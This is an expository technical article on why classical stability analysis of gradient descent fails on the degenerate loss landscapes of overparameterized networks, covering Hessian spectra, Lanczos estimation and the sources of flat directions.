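# Why classical stability analysis fails on the degenerate loss landscapes of overparameterized networks

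## What classical stability analysis assumes

Stability analysis determines whether a system at rest returns to its resting point after a small push. A marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl but not to the top of an upturned one, because the surface curves differently beneath it. Machine-learning researchers apply the same reasoning to neural network training, where the resting point is a finished solution and the push is the remaining error in the network's settings. The analysis gives a well-known limit on the size of a training step. Its derivation approximates the surface near the solution as a quadratic bowl. In large networks the surface looks more like a long valley with steep walls and an almost level floor, so parts of the derivation no longer apply.

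### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A neural network is a function with D adjustable numbers, called parameters, written together as θ. Each training example pairs an input with the output the network should produce. The training loss L(θ) is the average mismatch between the network's outputs and these target outputs. For numerical outputs, the mismatch is often measured as half the squared difference. The loss landscape is the training loss viewed as a function of all D parameters, and training searches for parameter values that make the loss small.

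A function of one parameter has a slope and a curvature at each point. With D parameters there are D slopes, which together form the gradient ∇L(θ), a vector that points in the direction of steepest ascent. A parameter setting with zero gradient is a critical point. Moving along one parameter can change the slope along another, so describing curvature takes a D-by-D table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, H. The Hessian is symmetric, so we can always rotate the axes until it has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. The new axes are the Hessian's eigenvectors, and the diagonal entries are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is called the sharpness.

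Gradient descent, the simplest training method, takes repeated steps downhill:

θ → θ − η∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

### The 2/η threshold

*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) studies the update rule as a map from each parameter setting to the next, rather than following a single training run step by step. The fixed points of this map are the points where the gradient is zero, which are the critical points of the loss. Under Lyapunov's definition, which *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) adopts, a fixed point is stable if, for any chosen distance, every run that starts close enough to the point stays within that distance of it forever.

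To test a minimum θ\* for stability, displace the parameters from it by a small amount d. The gradient is zero at θ\* itself, and close by it grows in proportion to the displacement, so that ∇L(θ\* + d) ≈ Hd. One step of gradient descent therefore turns d into

d − ηHd = (I − ηH)d,

where I is the identity matrix. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the matrix I − ηH does nothing but multiply by 1 − ηλ. After t steps the displacement in that direction is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times what it was, and no direction interferes with any other. It dies away if the multiplier lies strictly between −1 and 1, which means 0 < ηλ < 2. When every eigenvalue is positive, the largest one sets the limit:

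ηλmax < 2, or equivalently λmax < 2/η.

Keeping only the first-order term of the gradient is equivalent to approximating the loss as a quadratic. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the calculation is exact at any distance.

For example, the two-parameter loss L = ½(x² + 10y²) has curvatures 1 and 10, so the threshold for the learning rate is 2/10 = 0.2. If training starts at x = 1, y = 1, the initial loss is 5.5.

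| Learning rate | Multiplier for x (curvature 1) | Multiplier for y (curvature 10) | Position after 20 steps | Loss after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | (0.12, 0) | 0.007 |
| 0.19 | 0.81 | −0.9 | (0.015, 0.12) | 0.074 |
| 0.21 | 0.79 | −1.1 | (0.009, 6.7) | 226 |

With a step size of 0.1, the steep coordinate reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.19, it overshoots on every step but ends up a little closer to the minimum each time. At 0.21, it overshoots and ends up a little further away each time, while the shallow coordinate continues to converge. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) work through a similar case, with curvatures 20 and 1, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They describe the iterates as diverging along one eigenvector while converging along the other.

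The instability may not show in the loss at first. If the third run starts at y = 0.001 instead of y = 1, the loss falls for 19 steps because the progress in x outweighs a growing but still tiny oscillation in y. From the twentieth step on, the loss rises without end.

The same multipliers determine the speed of training. Gabriel Goh's 2017 article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best constant learning rate for a quadratic by making the flattest and steepest directions converge equally fast, which gives η = 2/(λmin + λmax). In the example, this is 2/11, or about 0.18, with multipliers of 0.82 and −0.82. The speed then depends on the condition number, κ = λmax/λmin. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives roughly (κ/2) log(1/ε) as the number of steps needed to shrink the error by a factor ε. With curvatures of 1 and 10, reducing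 the error to one per cent of its initial value takes about 23 steps. If the smallest eigenvalue is zero, κ is infinite and the formula gives no finite number of steps.

Neural-network researchers have used these results for decades. In *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, from the early 1990s, LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter recommended setting η to 1/λmax, half the largest value that converges. They also found a way to estimate λmax with little computation, without computing the Hessian. They trained two networks on handwritten digits at a range of learning rates. Over the first five passes through the data, the rate their method predicted was very close to the best one.

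### The descent lemma

A second classical argument arrives at the same number without mentioning a minimum. Suppose that the curvature of the loss is nowhere greater than some constant K, in any direction. (Textbooks call such a loss K-smooth, or say that its gradient is Lipschitz continuous.) Then a parabola of curvature K that touches the landscape at θ lies above it everywhere else, so for any step s

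L(θ + s) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·s + (K/2)‖s‖².

Put in the gradient step s = −η∇L(θ), and the descent lemma follows:

L(θ − η∇L(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L(θ)‖².

When η is below 2/K, the bracket is positive and every step from a non-critical point lowers the loss. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/K, the same value recommended in the 1990s.

The lemma needs only an upper bound on curvature, so it still holds when eigenvalues are zero or negative, unlike the analysis around a minimum. But its conclusion is weaker. If the loss is bounded below, summing the guaranteed decreases shows that the gradient must become small, but not that the parameters converge to a point. The curvature bound is also restrictive. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar point out that analyzing models used in practice requires giving up both the global bound on curvature and the bound on the learning rate. Their smallest example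 is a network that multiplies its two parameters together and should output 1, with loss ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)². At its minima the sharpness is θ₁² + θ₂², which grows without limit as one parameter grows and the other shrinks, so no constant K bounds the curvature everywhere. One can instead bound the curvature only along the training path, but as Cohen and colleagues note, this still requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η throughout.

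### Negative and zero eigenvalues

A negative eigenvalue −μ means that the landscape curves downwards along its eigenvector. The multiplier is then 1 + ημ, which is greater than 1 for every positive learning rate. With a curvature of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, it is 1.1. The distance from the critical point then grows at the same rate as in the unstable run in the table, but the parameters move steadily to one side instead of jumping back and forth. A smaller learning rate slows the departure but doesn't prevent it. A critical point with both positive and negative eigenvalues is a saddle. Gradient descent almost never ends at a critical point with negative curvature. Jason Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that, under fairly general conditions, the set of starting points that lead to one has zero volume. Leaving can still take many steps. With η = 0.1, moving from a distance of 0.001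 to a distance of 1 takes about 73 steps when the curvature is −1 and about 6,900 when it is −0.01.

A zero eigenvalue gives a multiplier of 1 − η·0 = 1, whatever the learning rate, so to first order a displacement in that direction neither grows nor shrinks. The actual outcome depends on terms that the linearization drops. For example, x⁴, −x⁴, x³ and the constant 0 all have zero slope and the same zero Hessian at x = 0, but gradient descent behaves differently on each. Starting near zero, it moves slowly towards zero on x⁴ and slowly away from it on −x⁴. On x³ it approaches zero from the right but moves away on the left, and on the constant it stays where it starts. Even where the point is stable, the classical formulas do not describe the speed of gradient descent. With η = 0.1, moving from 0.1 to 0.05 on x⁴ takes about 375 steps, compared with seven in a direction of curvature 1.

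A critical point with at least one zero eigenvalue is degenerate. Dynamical systems theory has tools for such points, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) uses the standard one, which is to study the motion within the centre manifold, a curved surface tangent to the directions whose multipliers have size exactly 1. If all the other multipliers are smaller than 1 in size, stability depends entirely on this motion, which in turn depends on third and higher derivatives of the loss.

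A multiplier has size 1 when ηλ is exactly 2, which gives −1, or when the eigenvalue λ is zero, which gives +1. Chemnitz and colleagues state the theorem that a minimum is stable if all multipliers are smaller than 1 in size and unstable if any is larger. When all eigenvalues are positive, this leaves only the learning rate 2/λmax undecided, and nobody would choose that exact value by accident. At a degenerate minimum, some multiplier equals 1 at every learning rate, so the theorem cannot be used to show that the minimum is stable.

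### Counting parameters against equations

Whether degenerate minima are unusual or typical depends largely on how the number of parameters compares with the number of equations the network must satisfy to fit the data. If the training set has N examples and the network gives q output numbers for each, a perfect fit means satisfying qN equations in D unknowns, which are the network's parameters. Chemnitz and colleagues call the problem overdetermined if D < qN and overparameterized if D > qN.

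In the overdetermined case, there is generically no perfect fit, and the best fit is a single point. In the overparameterized case, a perfect fit, if one exists, is usually one of infinitely many. Having more parameters than equations does not guarantee a perfect fit, because the equations are nonlinear. At any perfect fit, however, the Hessian has at most qN non-zero eigenvalues, so at least D − qN are zero. A small network in Dive into Deep Learning has 25 parameters and fits 16 points with one output each, so any exact fit has at least nine directions with a multiplier of 1. The two-parameter network of Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar has one equation, θ₁θ₂ = 1. Its solutions form a hyperbola, along which the loss and the second eigenvalue are both zero.

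Of the two digit networks of LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, only the second had more parameters than equations. The first had 1,278 free parameters and 1,000 training examples with ten outputs each, hence 10,000 equations. The second had 23,860 weights and only 3,000 equations. The predicted learning rate worked for both, which makes sense because the rule uses only the largest eigenvalue, and having many zero eigenvalues does not change it. Degeneracy therefore does not prevent choosing a reasonable first learning rate, but it causes problems for stronger conclusions about where training ends up and what happens beyond the stability threshold.

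### The five premises

The classical argument depends on five assumptions when applied to neural networks. Not every conclusion requires all five; for example, the descent lemma does not require the first or the fourth.

**1. The minimum is isolated, and its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue.** Under this premise, the eigenvalues determine stability, and "returning to the minimum" has a clear meaning. The premise fails in overparameterized networks, by the count above, and also in simpler networks that only multiply matrices together. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of these simpler networks, reports that none of their critical points is isolated under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. The Hessian is therefore singular at every critical point and may not be enough to classify it.

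**2. The quadratic approximation holds over the distance that training moves, so curvature above 2/η means divergence.** The multiplier calculation shows that parameters near a too-sharp minimum move away from it. On a quadratic they keep moving away forever, but on other functions they may settle elsewhere. Dive into Deep Learning gives a one-variable example, the function x cos(0.15πx), which has a deep minimum near 7.27 with curvature 1.81 and a shallower one near −1.83 with curvature 0.98. Starting from x = 10, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 reaches the deep minimum. A learning rate of 2 makes that minimum unstable, with a multiplier of −2.62, and gradient descent settles in the shallow one. The conventional rule for choosing learning rates is nonetheless based on the quadratic approximation. As Cohen and colleagues summarize it, the rule forbids any learning rate above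 2/λmax at the current point. Whether training real networks obeys this limit has to be tested empirically.

**3. Every step follows the same loss.** The power (1 − ηλ)ᵗ comes from applying one fixed map t times. Most training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the loss, its Hessian and the eigenvectors change from step to step, and one can no longer treat each direction separately. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter already trained on one example at a time, with a learning rate derived from the average Hessian. The 2/η condition is widely accepted for full gradient descent, but there are several competing definitions of stability for random batches.

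**4. Training is near a point with no negative curvature.** The condition ηλmax < 2 is sufficient for stability only if no eigenvalue is negative. If one is negative, the quadratic approximation has no minimum, and gradient descent on it diverges at any learning rate, even when the sharpness is well below 2/η. Training also spends much of its time far from any critical point, where eigenvalues can be negative.

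**5. Curvature at a solution indicates how good the solution is and how the network will behave.** People add this premise to the mathematics of stability when they try to explain why trained networks work well on new data. They argue that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η, so a large learning rate selects flat minima, and flat minima generalize better. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) cites seven studies, published between 2018 and 2025, that use linear stability to investigate which minima training reaches. The limit on sharpness is a theorem under suitable conditions on the loss, except for a set of starting points with zero volume. The link between flatness and generalization is, according to Chemnitz and colleagues, at least a heuristic association, with some experiments in its favour. Cohen and colleagues, who did much to make sharpness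 a standard measurement, state that they do not claim it has any connection to generalization.

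## What measured Hessian spectra look like

The first premise requires a minimum whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. An overparameterized network cannot meet this requirement at a perfect fit because it has more parameters than equations to satisfy. But most training stops short of a perfect fit, and the number of parameters and equations doesn't determine the size of the other eigenvalues, so researchers have to measure them. For a network with a few thousand parameters, a computer can write out the Hessian and find every eigenvalue. With 28 million parameters, the matrix has almost 800 trillion entries and would fill about three petabytes, so researchers estimate the spectrum (the full set of eigenvalues) without forming the matrix.

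### Estimating a spectrum without the matrix

The estimate needs only one operation, which is to multiply the Hessian by a vector. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction v. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in the first place, can produce Hv for the price of a few gradients. The alternative is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and take the difference:

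Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε,

where ε is a small step. For the loss ½(x² + 10y²), whose gradient is (x, 10y), a step along the y-axis gives Hv = (0, 10).

The Lanczos algorithm, which dates from 1950, turns a series of these products into approximate eigenvalues. It starts with a random vector v₁ of length 1 and computes Hv₁. The curvature along v₁ is α₁ = v₁·Hv₁. Subtracting α₁v₁ from Hv₁ leaves a remainder perpendicular to v₁, with length β₁. Dividing this remainder by β₁ gives the next direction, v₂. Every later step multiplies the newest vector by H and subtracts the parts that lie along the two most recent vectors. After m steps, the α's fill the diagonal of a small m-by-m matrix T, the β's fill the places next to the diagonal, and all other entries are zero. The eigenvalues of T, which are easy to compute, approximate eigenvalues of H. The largest and smallest usually become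 accurate first.

In the two-parameter example, starting from v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 gives α₁ = 5.5, β₁ = 4.5 and α₂ = 5.5. The eigenvalues of T are then 5.5 ± 4.5, or 10 and 1, which are the two true curvatures.

*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) estimates how all of the millions of eigenvalues are distributed, not just a few extreme ones. It uses stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a method from numerical analysis that approximates a smoothed histogram in which a narrow Gaussian bump replaces each eigenvalue. The method starts from a random vector, which on average has an equal share along every eigenvector and so samples the whole spectrum evenly. It runs m Lanczos steps and places a bump at each eigenvalue of T, weighted by the squared first component of the matching eigenvector of T. In the example both weights are ½,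 so the estimate correctly puts half of the eigenvalues at 1 and half at 10. Averaging over several random starting vectors reduces the chance variation.

Ghorbani and colleagues checked the method on a network with 15,910 parameters, for which they could compute the exact spectrum. With 90 Lanczos steps and ten starting vectors, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. The method is slow. For ResNet-18, an image classifier with over 11 million parameters, 90 steps on the ImageNet photograph collection took about 20 hours, roughly half as long as training the network.

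### What the estimates can miss

Ghorbani and colleagues smoothed each eigenvalue into a bump with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of 0.0001 looks the same as an eigenvalue of zero in their plots. Such plots can show that most eigenvalues are close to zero, but not that any are exactly zero.

Too few Lanczos steps can create false features in the estimated spectrum, because m steps from one starting vector give only m bumps. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) used 128 steps for ordinary spectra and 2,048 for spectra on a logarithmic scale. Even so, one of the logarithmic plots has an empty stretch between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, which Papyan attributed to too few steps rather than to a real gap.

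The Lanczos vectors are perpendicular to one another in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors gradually destroy this property and cause extra copies of eigenvalues, called ghosts, to appear in the output. Re-orthogonalization corrects this by subtracting from each new vector the parts that lie along all earlier ones. This requires keeping every vector in memory, and each has as many entries as the model has parameters. Ghorbani and colleagues did this with 90 vectors. Papyan kept only three and found that ghosts did little harm to the overall density in tests on synthetic matrices. But when ghosts are present, the number of times a value appears in the output does not show how many eigenvalues have that value.

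The finite-difference formula adds its own error. If ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points. If ε is too small, the two gradients are almost equal and rounding error dominates their difference. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, derived the ε that best balances these two errors. It is about 10⁻³ to 10⁻² in 32-bit arithmetic, with a typical error of 10⁻⁵ in the Hessian-vector product, and about 10⁻¹ in the 16-bit format bfloat16, with an error of 10⁻². They also varied ε on Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters. Outliers stood out clearly for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, somewhat below the predicted range. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

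### Small networks: a bulk and a few outliers

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun, Bottou and LeCun computed exact spectra for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After training, almost all eigenvalues lay in a bulk close to zero, with a few large outliers separated from it. Adding hidden units added eigenvalues near zero and left the outliers largely unchanged.

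The same pattern appeared when networks with 18 to 434 parameters learned a simpler task, separating two clouds of points in a plane. Each spectrum had two outliers. When Sagun, Bottou and LeCun spread the clouds until they overlapped, the two outliers grew by more than they varied between random initializations. They concluded that the bulk depends on the architecture and the outliers on the data. They also noted that training had not strictly reached a critical point, because the gradient was small but not zero, and that a few slightly negative eigenvalues remained.

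A year later, Sagun, Evci and colleagues tested both parts of this conclusion in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017). They trained networks of 4,000 to 5,500 parameters to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters. In the spectra with a visible gap, the number of eigenvalues above the gap matched the number of classes. They also trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 digits, and the upper end of the spectrum kept its shape as the networks grew. Negative eigenvalues persisted long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

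In their 2017 paper, Sagun, Evci and colleagues also questioned whether minima are isolated. They trained an AlexNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, first with batches of 1,000 images and then with batches of 32. The second stage improved accuracy by about one percentage point. The loss showed no barrier along the straight line between the end points of the two stages. A flat spectrum at one point cannot establish that two solutions are connected in this way, because it describes only the immediate surroundings of that point.

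### Larger networks and class structure

Ghorbani and colleagues extended the measurements to networks with up to 27 million parameters and followed the spectrum during training. In ResNet-32, trained on CIFAR-10, large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but vanished within the first 400 steps. From then on, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero. ResNet-32 has about 460,000 parameters, so at most 46 eigenvalues were not close to zero.

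The number of equations cannot explain a bulk of that size. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with ten outputs each, supply 500,000 equations, more than the network has parameters, so the count forces few or no eigenvalues to be zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2016 paper, also reports that the bulk persists when training examples far outnumber parameters.

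Two of the earlier findings did not hold everywhere. The outliers depended on batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using their mean and variance over the current batch. Ghorbani and colleagues found large outliers far from the bulk in networks without batch normalization, and these moved back towards the bulk when it was used. Negative eigenvalues were also not always negligible. At the end of training on ImageNet, the negative eigenvalues of ResNet-18 had a total size of 0.434 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.449 for the positive ones. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that negative eigenvalues were negligible in earlier work because it used small datasets, on which a network can reach zero classification error. On ImageNet, even a much larger network would not reach zero loss.

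Papyan's 2018 study found outliers at full scale in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, on several datasets. Their number was again about equal to the number of classes. In a follow-up, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020), the pattern is more detailed. For C classes, a typical spectrum has

- one eigenvalue far above the rest,
- C − 1 further outliers,
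- a "mini-bulk" of C(C − 1) smaller ones, and
- the main bulk.

With ten classes, that makes 1 + 9 + 90 = 100 eigenvalues outside the main bulk, however many parameters the network has.

To find the cause of each group, Papyan computed the gradient that each training example would produce under every possible label, right or wrong. Papyan then averaged these gradients over all examples, over each class, and over each pair of true and assumed class, built a matrix from each set of averages, and subtracted it from the matrix under study. Removing the overall average eliminated the top outlier, removing the class averages eliminated the next C − 1, and removing the pair averages eliminated the mini-bulk. This is stronger evidence than a matching count because it identifies the directions as well as their number. Papyan presents the four-part pattern as a schematic, and its exact appearance varies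 between networks.

### A language model with 120 billion parameters

All of these networks are small by current standards. Granziol and Juarev estimated spectra for several open language models, the largest of which was OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. That model does not fit on one processor, so they divided it among many and shifted the parameters of each part in place to compute the finite differences. They could not simplify the calculation by treating each layer separately, because ignoring the curvature between layers produced an average error of 94 per cent in the Hessian-vector product on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters.

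For the 120-billion-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev used text from WikiText-2 in sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), with ε = 10⁻⁴, ten Lanczos steps and no re-orthogonalization. The resulting spectrum contains very large negative eigenvalues. They infer from these that the model has not memorized this text, since the loss still falls steeply in some directions. They call the plot "only indicative" because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

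One reason for caution is that WikiText-2 may not resemble the model's training data, so the measured curvature may differ from that of the training loss. The parameters also may not be near a critical point of the measured loss. Ten steps can roughly locate the extreme eigenvalues, but they cannot resolve the billions in the bulk. Rounding may also have affected the result, although Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious sign of it. A random step of total length 10⁻⁴, spread over 120 billion parameters, moves a typical parameter by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is less than the 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ at which the outliers had already disappeared in Pythia-160M.

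### Why a single batch exaggerates negative curvature

Estimates for large models often use only a small part of the data, and this biases the smallest eigenvalue downwards. Let H_B be the Hessian on a random batch B, so that its average over batches is the full Hessian H. Let u be the direction in which the full loss has its lowest curvature, λmin(H). On each batch, the smallest eigenvalue is the lowest curvature in any direction, so it cannot exceed the curvature along u. Averaged over batches, the curvature along u is exactly λmin(H). Therefore

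E[λmin(H_B)] ≤ λmin(H),

where E denotes the average over batches. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average. The same reasoning, with the signs reversed, shows that batches exaggerate the largest eigenvalue.

The bias can create negative curvature where the full loss has none. Suppose a loss has two parameters and two equally likely batches. The first batch has curvatures 3 and −1 along the two axes, and the second has −1 and 3. The smallest eigenvalue is −1 for each batch, but the full loss is their average and has curvature 1 in every direction.

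*Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024) compares the curvature along one batch's extreme eigenvectors with the curvature along the same directions on a different batch. Unless the two batches share those eigenvectors, the direction of highest curvature on the first batch is generally less curved on the second, and the direction of most negative curvature is less negatively curved.

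In the estimate for the 120-billion-parameter model, the limited sample of text tends to make the smallest eigenvalue too negative. Using only ten Lanczos steps has the opposite effect, because in exact arithmetic the algorithm never returns a value below the true smallest eigenvalue of the matrix it works on. Granziol and Juarev did not have the resources to repeat this run with different amounts of text, so the net error is unknown. On Pythia-160M, they found that using 30 times as much text made no meaningful difference to the spectrum.

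A large enough sample of the training data can be adequate for estimating the Hessian's extreme eigenvalues. For an image classifier with more than three million parameters, *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that the ten largest and ten smallest eigenvalues computed on a fixed 5 per cent of the training set were close to those computed on the whole set. For language models, the curvature of the expected loss over all text is more informative, and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) tracks it throughout pretraining.

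### Exactly zero, numerically zero and small

A measurement in ordinary computer arithmetic can show that an eigenvalue is numerically zero, meaning smaller than the rounding error, but it cannot show that the eigenvalue is exactly zero. That requires a mathematical argument, such as counting the equations at a perfect fit.

In *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021) found numerically zero eigenvalues when they computed exact Hessians to study the spacing between neighbouring eigenvalues. They had to discard every eigenvalue smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude before the spacings agreed with random matrix theory. In a digit classifier with 20,060 parameters, this removed between 29 and 40 per cent of the spectrum, depending on the batch. The true share of numerically zero eigenvalues may be higher, because standard eigenvalue routines make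 errors far larger than 10⁻²⁰ when the largest eigenvalue is around 1.

An eigenvalue that is small but clearly positive satisfies the first premise. If all the others are positive too, the minimum is isolated, and the classical theorem guarantees that gradient descent with a small enough learning rate will return to it after a small displacement. But returning can take longer than the whole training run. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.0001, halving a displacement takes about 69,000 steps. These nearly flat directions can't be ignored, because their small curvatures can add up. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalization, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the total absolute curvature.

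### How many directions are flat?

Counting flat directions requires a threshold below which a curvature counts as flat. If the spectrum has a wide gap, the exact threshold hardly matters. For example, if ten eigenvalues lie near 1 and 990 lie below 10⁻⁸, every threshold in between gives 990 flat directions. But if 1,000 eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold of 10⁻³ gives about 700 flat directions and a threshold of 10⁻⁷ gives about 300, with no gap in the spectrum to make either count more correct.

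Counts of outliers have the same weakness. Sagun, Evci and colleagues compared three rules for separating outliers from the bulk: cutting at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, cutting at the largest ratio between them, and looking for the bend in a plot of the ranked eigenvalues. The table shows three of their networks, all trained by gradient descent, which differ in the number of classes and in the activation function (the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input).

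| Activation function | Classes | Outliers by largest difference | Outliers by largest ratio | Outliers by bend in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |
| ReLU | 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| tanh | 5 | 2 | 17 | no value given |

The rules give similar results for the first network and very different results for the third, so the match between outliers and classes depends partly on whether the spectrum has a clear gap between the outliers and the other eigenvalues.

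There may be no natural place within the bulk to set a threshold. For VGG11, Papyan subtracted the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian built from first derivatives of the network's outputs. The remainder accounted for most of the bulk, and its eigenvalue density fell roughly as |λ|⁻²·² over part of the range. Under this law, lowering the threshold by a factor of ten multiplies the number of eigenvalues above it by about 16, wherever the threshold starts within that range.

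Researchers who count flat directions choose a threshold to suit their purpose. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, move trained networks along flat directions while keeping their outputs nearly unchanged. They treat a direction as flat if its curvature is below some fraction of the largest eigenvalue, and they choose this fraction for each experiment, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. Two published counts of flat directions are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold, or if each spectrum has a gap that contains both thresholds.

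## Where the flat directions come from

The bulk of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues appears in networks with 18 parameters and in networks with millions, trained on synthetic clusters or on photographs. Researchers have traced it to having fewer training equations than parameters, to uneven input data, and to exact or approximate symmetries. Each explanation accounts for some of the flat directions, and most of the explanations split the Hessian into the same two parts.

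### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual term

Take a network with one output f(θ) and a single training example with target y, and let the loss be ½(f − y)². The chain rule gives the gradient (f − y)∇f. Differentiating once more gives

H = ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

The first term is the Gauss–Newton matrix. The curvature it contributes along a unit vector v is (∇f·v)², the squared rate at which the output changes in that direction, so it is never negative. The second term, the residual term, is the curvature of the output multiplied by the remaining error. It can have either sign, and it is zero at a perfect fit. For a whole training set, both terms are averages over the examples.

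With q outputs and a general loss, the Gauss–Newton matrix for one example is JᵀAJ, where J is the q-by-D table of first derivatives of the outputs and A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error, A is the identity. Classifiers usually turn their outputs into class probabilities p with the softmax function and use the cross-entropy loss, −log of the probability of the correct class, which gives A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe (2024), in *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*, point out that this A is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class. If that happens on every example, the Gauss–Newton matrix is zero and only the residual term is left.

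An older account, which Vysogorets and colleagues summarize, attributes the outliers to the Gauss–Newton matrix and the bulk to the residual term. This fits Papyan's experiment on VGG11, in which most of the bulk remained after he subtracted the Gauss–Newton matrix from the Hessian. But the account does not explain why the Gauss–Newton matrix is so close to zero in almost every direction.

### Fewer equations than parameters

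One source of flat directions is the excess of parameters over equations described earlier, which limits the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix at every parameter setting. The matrix ∇f∇fᵀ maps every vector to a multiple of ∇f, so its rank is at most one. An example with q outputs adds at most q to the rank, and N examples add at most qN. The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore has at least D − qN zero eigenvalues when the number of parameters D is larger than qN. With softmax and cross-entropy, the rank is at most (q − 1)N, because adding the same number to all outputs of an example leaves its probabilities unchanged.

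At a perfect fit, the residual term vanishes, so the Hessian has the same zero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton matrix. Elsewhere, the residual term can give these flat directions some curvature. Suppose a network the size of VGG11, with 28 million parameters, learns 50,000 images in ten classes. At most 450,000 eigenvalues of its Gauss–Newton matrix are non-zero, so the residual term supplies all the curvature in a space of more than 27 million dimensions. The count explains why there is so little curvature in that space.

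Yossi Arjevani objects to this explanation in the 2026 paper *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*. The bulk persists when examples outnumber parameters, and also in the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution instead of a finite sample. In both cases D − qN is negative and the bound gives no information. Arjevani also finds many exact zero eigenvalues at points where the residual term is not negligible, which a bound on the Gauss–Newton matrix alone cannot explain. The bound is a theorem and still holds, but something else must produce flat directions when data are plentiful.

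The training loss and the expected loss of a ReLU network can differ in curvature because each unit outputs max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. Arjevani gives the example of the output max(0, x − w), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. For any single x, the second derivative with respect to w is zero except at the kink, so automatic differentiation returns zero however many samples one averages. The expected output still has curvature, about 0.40 at w = 0, because the kinks of different samples lie at different values of w. Some of the flatness measured in ReLU networks may therefore come from differentiating one example at a time.

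### How a symmetry flattens a direction

Many changes to a network's parameters leave its outputs unchanged. In a ReLU network, multiplying all of a hidden unit's incoming weights by a positive number c multiplies the unit's output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. The two-parameter network with output θ₁θ₂ has the same symmetry, so its parameters can move along a hyperbola without changing the output.

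To see what this does to the Hessian, suppose that a continuous family of transformations, indexed by a number α, leaves the loss unchanged, and that α = 0 leaves the parameters where they are. Let g(θ) be the velocity with which the parameters start to move as α increases from zero. The loss stays constant along this motion, so ∇L(θ)·g(θ) = 0 at every θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

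Hg + Gᵀ∇L = 0,

where G is the table of first derivatives of g. At a critical point the gradient is zero, which leaves Hg = 0. Unless g itself is zero, it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. For ReLU rescaling, g consists of the unit's incoming weights and the negatives of its outgoing weights, so each hidden unit with non-zero weights supplies one flat direction.

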